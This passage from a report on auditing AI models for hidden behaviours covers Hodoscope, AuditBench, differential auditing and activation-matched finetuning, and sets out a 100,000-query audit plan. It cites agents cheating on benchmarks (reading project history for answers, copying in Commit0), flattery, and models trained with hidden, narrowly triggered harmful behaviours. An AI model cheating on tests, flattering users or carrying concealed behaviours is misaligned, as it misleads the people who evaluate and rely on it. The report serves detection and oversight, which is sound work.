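| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |

The last row shows that picking actions only for their distance from those already read did worse than picking at random. The cheating formed clusters, while the most isolated actions were probably harmless oddities. Aiming for even coverage can still help an explorer reach new behaviour, but it is a poor way to choose what a person should read first.

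Hodoscope compares groups, so it reveals little if every group misbehaves equally often. A behaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. Many distinctive actions are just different ways of working rather than misbehaviour.

The study also gives a good reason to keep people involved. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading a project's history to find the answer, the model classified this as a routine step. It identified the problem only after it was given a report about that exploit.

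### How much the auditor has to know beforehand

*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* (2026) reports less encouraging results from games in which one team trained two similar models, one of them on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify that model. With convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, attacks on the models combined with hints gave the correct answer every time. Few of those methods carried over to language models, where effective audits needed some hints about the kind of input that mattered.

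AuditBench's agents had no such hints and still succeeded in more than a third of attempts with chat alone. But some of the behaviours they were looking for, such as flattery, appear in most replies. One model expressed its opposition to AI regulation only in discussions of specific laws, and agents using chat found it in one attempt out of 16. Hints probably matter most when a behaviour has a narrow trigger.

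Methods that do without hints also receive other help:

| Method | What the auditor supplies |
|---|---|
| Steering vectors | a prompt on a suitable subject, such as arithmetic |
| Abstractive red-teaming | a written principle and a model that scores violations |
| Hodoscope | a comparison group that behaves differently |
| Activation-matched finetuning | a similar model that is known to be clean |

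The last method, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), compares a suspect model with a public one that the auditor trusts. Training uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The auditor then searches a larger collection for prompts that come close to it. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance. However, an auditor who tests a developer's newest model may have no clean version to compare it with, because a fault can come from the original training.

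### A procedure for 100,000 queries

Suppose an auditor can send the target 100,000 queries, about as many as one search by Rahn and colleagues used. No study has tested the whole procedure below, and how to divide the budget is a matter of judgement. The last column separates what the evidence supports from what the auditor has to decide.

| Step | Queries | Evidence and judgement |
|---|---|---|
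| Sample ordinary use | 20,000 | Evidence: standard statistics |
| Choose a representation | 5,000 | Evidence that the choice matters; judgement about which is best |
| Search | 45,000 | Evidence for each method separately; judgement about the mix |
| Check for noise and triviality | 5,000 | Evidence that both occur; judgement about cut-offs |
| Recheck with a second judge | 0 | Evidence that single judges mislead |
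| Group by cause | 10,000 | Some evidence from small studies; judgement about repairs |
| Estimate the remainder | 15,000 | Evidence: standard statistics, for this search only |

The auditor samples ordinary use by drawing questions at random from real traffic, or from a public collection if real traffic is unavailable. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate and shows how often the judge raises false alarms on ordinary replies. The replies can also serve as a comparison group, as in Hodoscope.

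**Choosing a representation.** The auditor can test a representation by having a language model write pairs of prompts and comparing the target's replies. Two replies with the same fault on different subjects should lie closer together than a faulty and a correct reply on the same subject. If they don't, the representation mainly measures subject matter, and the search will mainly find differences in subject. Summaries of what the target did are a sensible starting point. When Zhong and colleagues embedded raw actions instead, the first confirmed case on SWE-bench dropped from third place to 31st. The auditor should also list the possible repairs before seeing any failures.

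An auditor could reasonably split the search budget equally, giving 15,000 queries each to an auxiliary model that writes varied prompts in several formats, a search over categories, and an explorer trained with a nearest-neighbour novelty reward. Nobody has compared all three on the same target, and an equal split would at least produce that comparison. Each search should have several starting points. If the auditor can access the target's activations, steering vectors can suggest further hypotheses, but a behaviour found by steering should count as a failure only after a real prompt has reproduced it.

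To check whether the explorer has been collecting random variation, the auditor can repeat the 100 most visited prompts 20 times each, which takes 2,000 queries. The other 3,000 queries are enough to test 150 failures in 20 new wordings each. A failure that appears only with its original wording may be real, but few users will encounter it. The auditor should also discard static skills, such as codes that only change the language of the reply.

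**A second judge rechecks the results.** This judge, which took no part in the search, grades all the reported failures and a random sample of the replies that passed. The replies are already recorded, so this needs no new queries. People then read the cases where the two judges disagree and some where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. Showing the second judge examples of what the search has found can help some models and hurt others. When Zhong and colleagues tried this with several models, the weaker ones improved, but GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86% to 58% at the same rate of false alarms, perhaps because the examples narrowed what it looked for.

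**Grouping by cause.** If 40 groups of similar failures remain, each gets 250 queries, enough to try five repairs with 50 reruns each. Some repairs can be changes to the prompt, such as removing the user's opinion or one attribute of a category. A good result would look like Commit0, where one change to the benchmark stopped the copying in five models. Repairs inside a large language model are harder, and some of the budget has to go to harmless questions to check that the target hasn't simply stopped answering.

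**Estimating the unlisted failures.** The auditor stops all training, draws 15,000 new prompts from the finished explorers and sorts the resulting failures into the existing groups. Because the groups were fixed before the sample was drawn, the share of failures that fit none of them can be estimated like any other proportion. If 1,500 prompts cause failures and every failure fits a group, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of the failures these explorers produce have an unlisted cause. Sorting only 300 of the failures would save a lot of work but raise that limit to 1%. If some failures don't fit, a Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen, and Chao's estimator gives a rough minimum for the total number of kinds.

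That limit does not apply to ordinary use, for which the auditor has only the first 20,000 queries. Using all 100,000 queries on ordinary use would lower the upper limit to about one failure in 33,000 queries. Even then, the invented target, which fails once in a million queries, would produce no failures about nine times out of ten.
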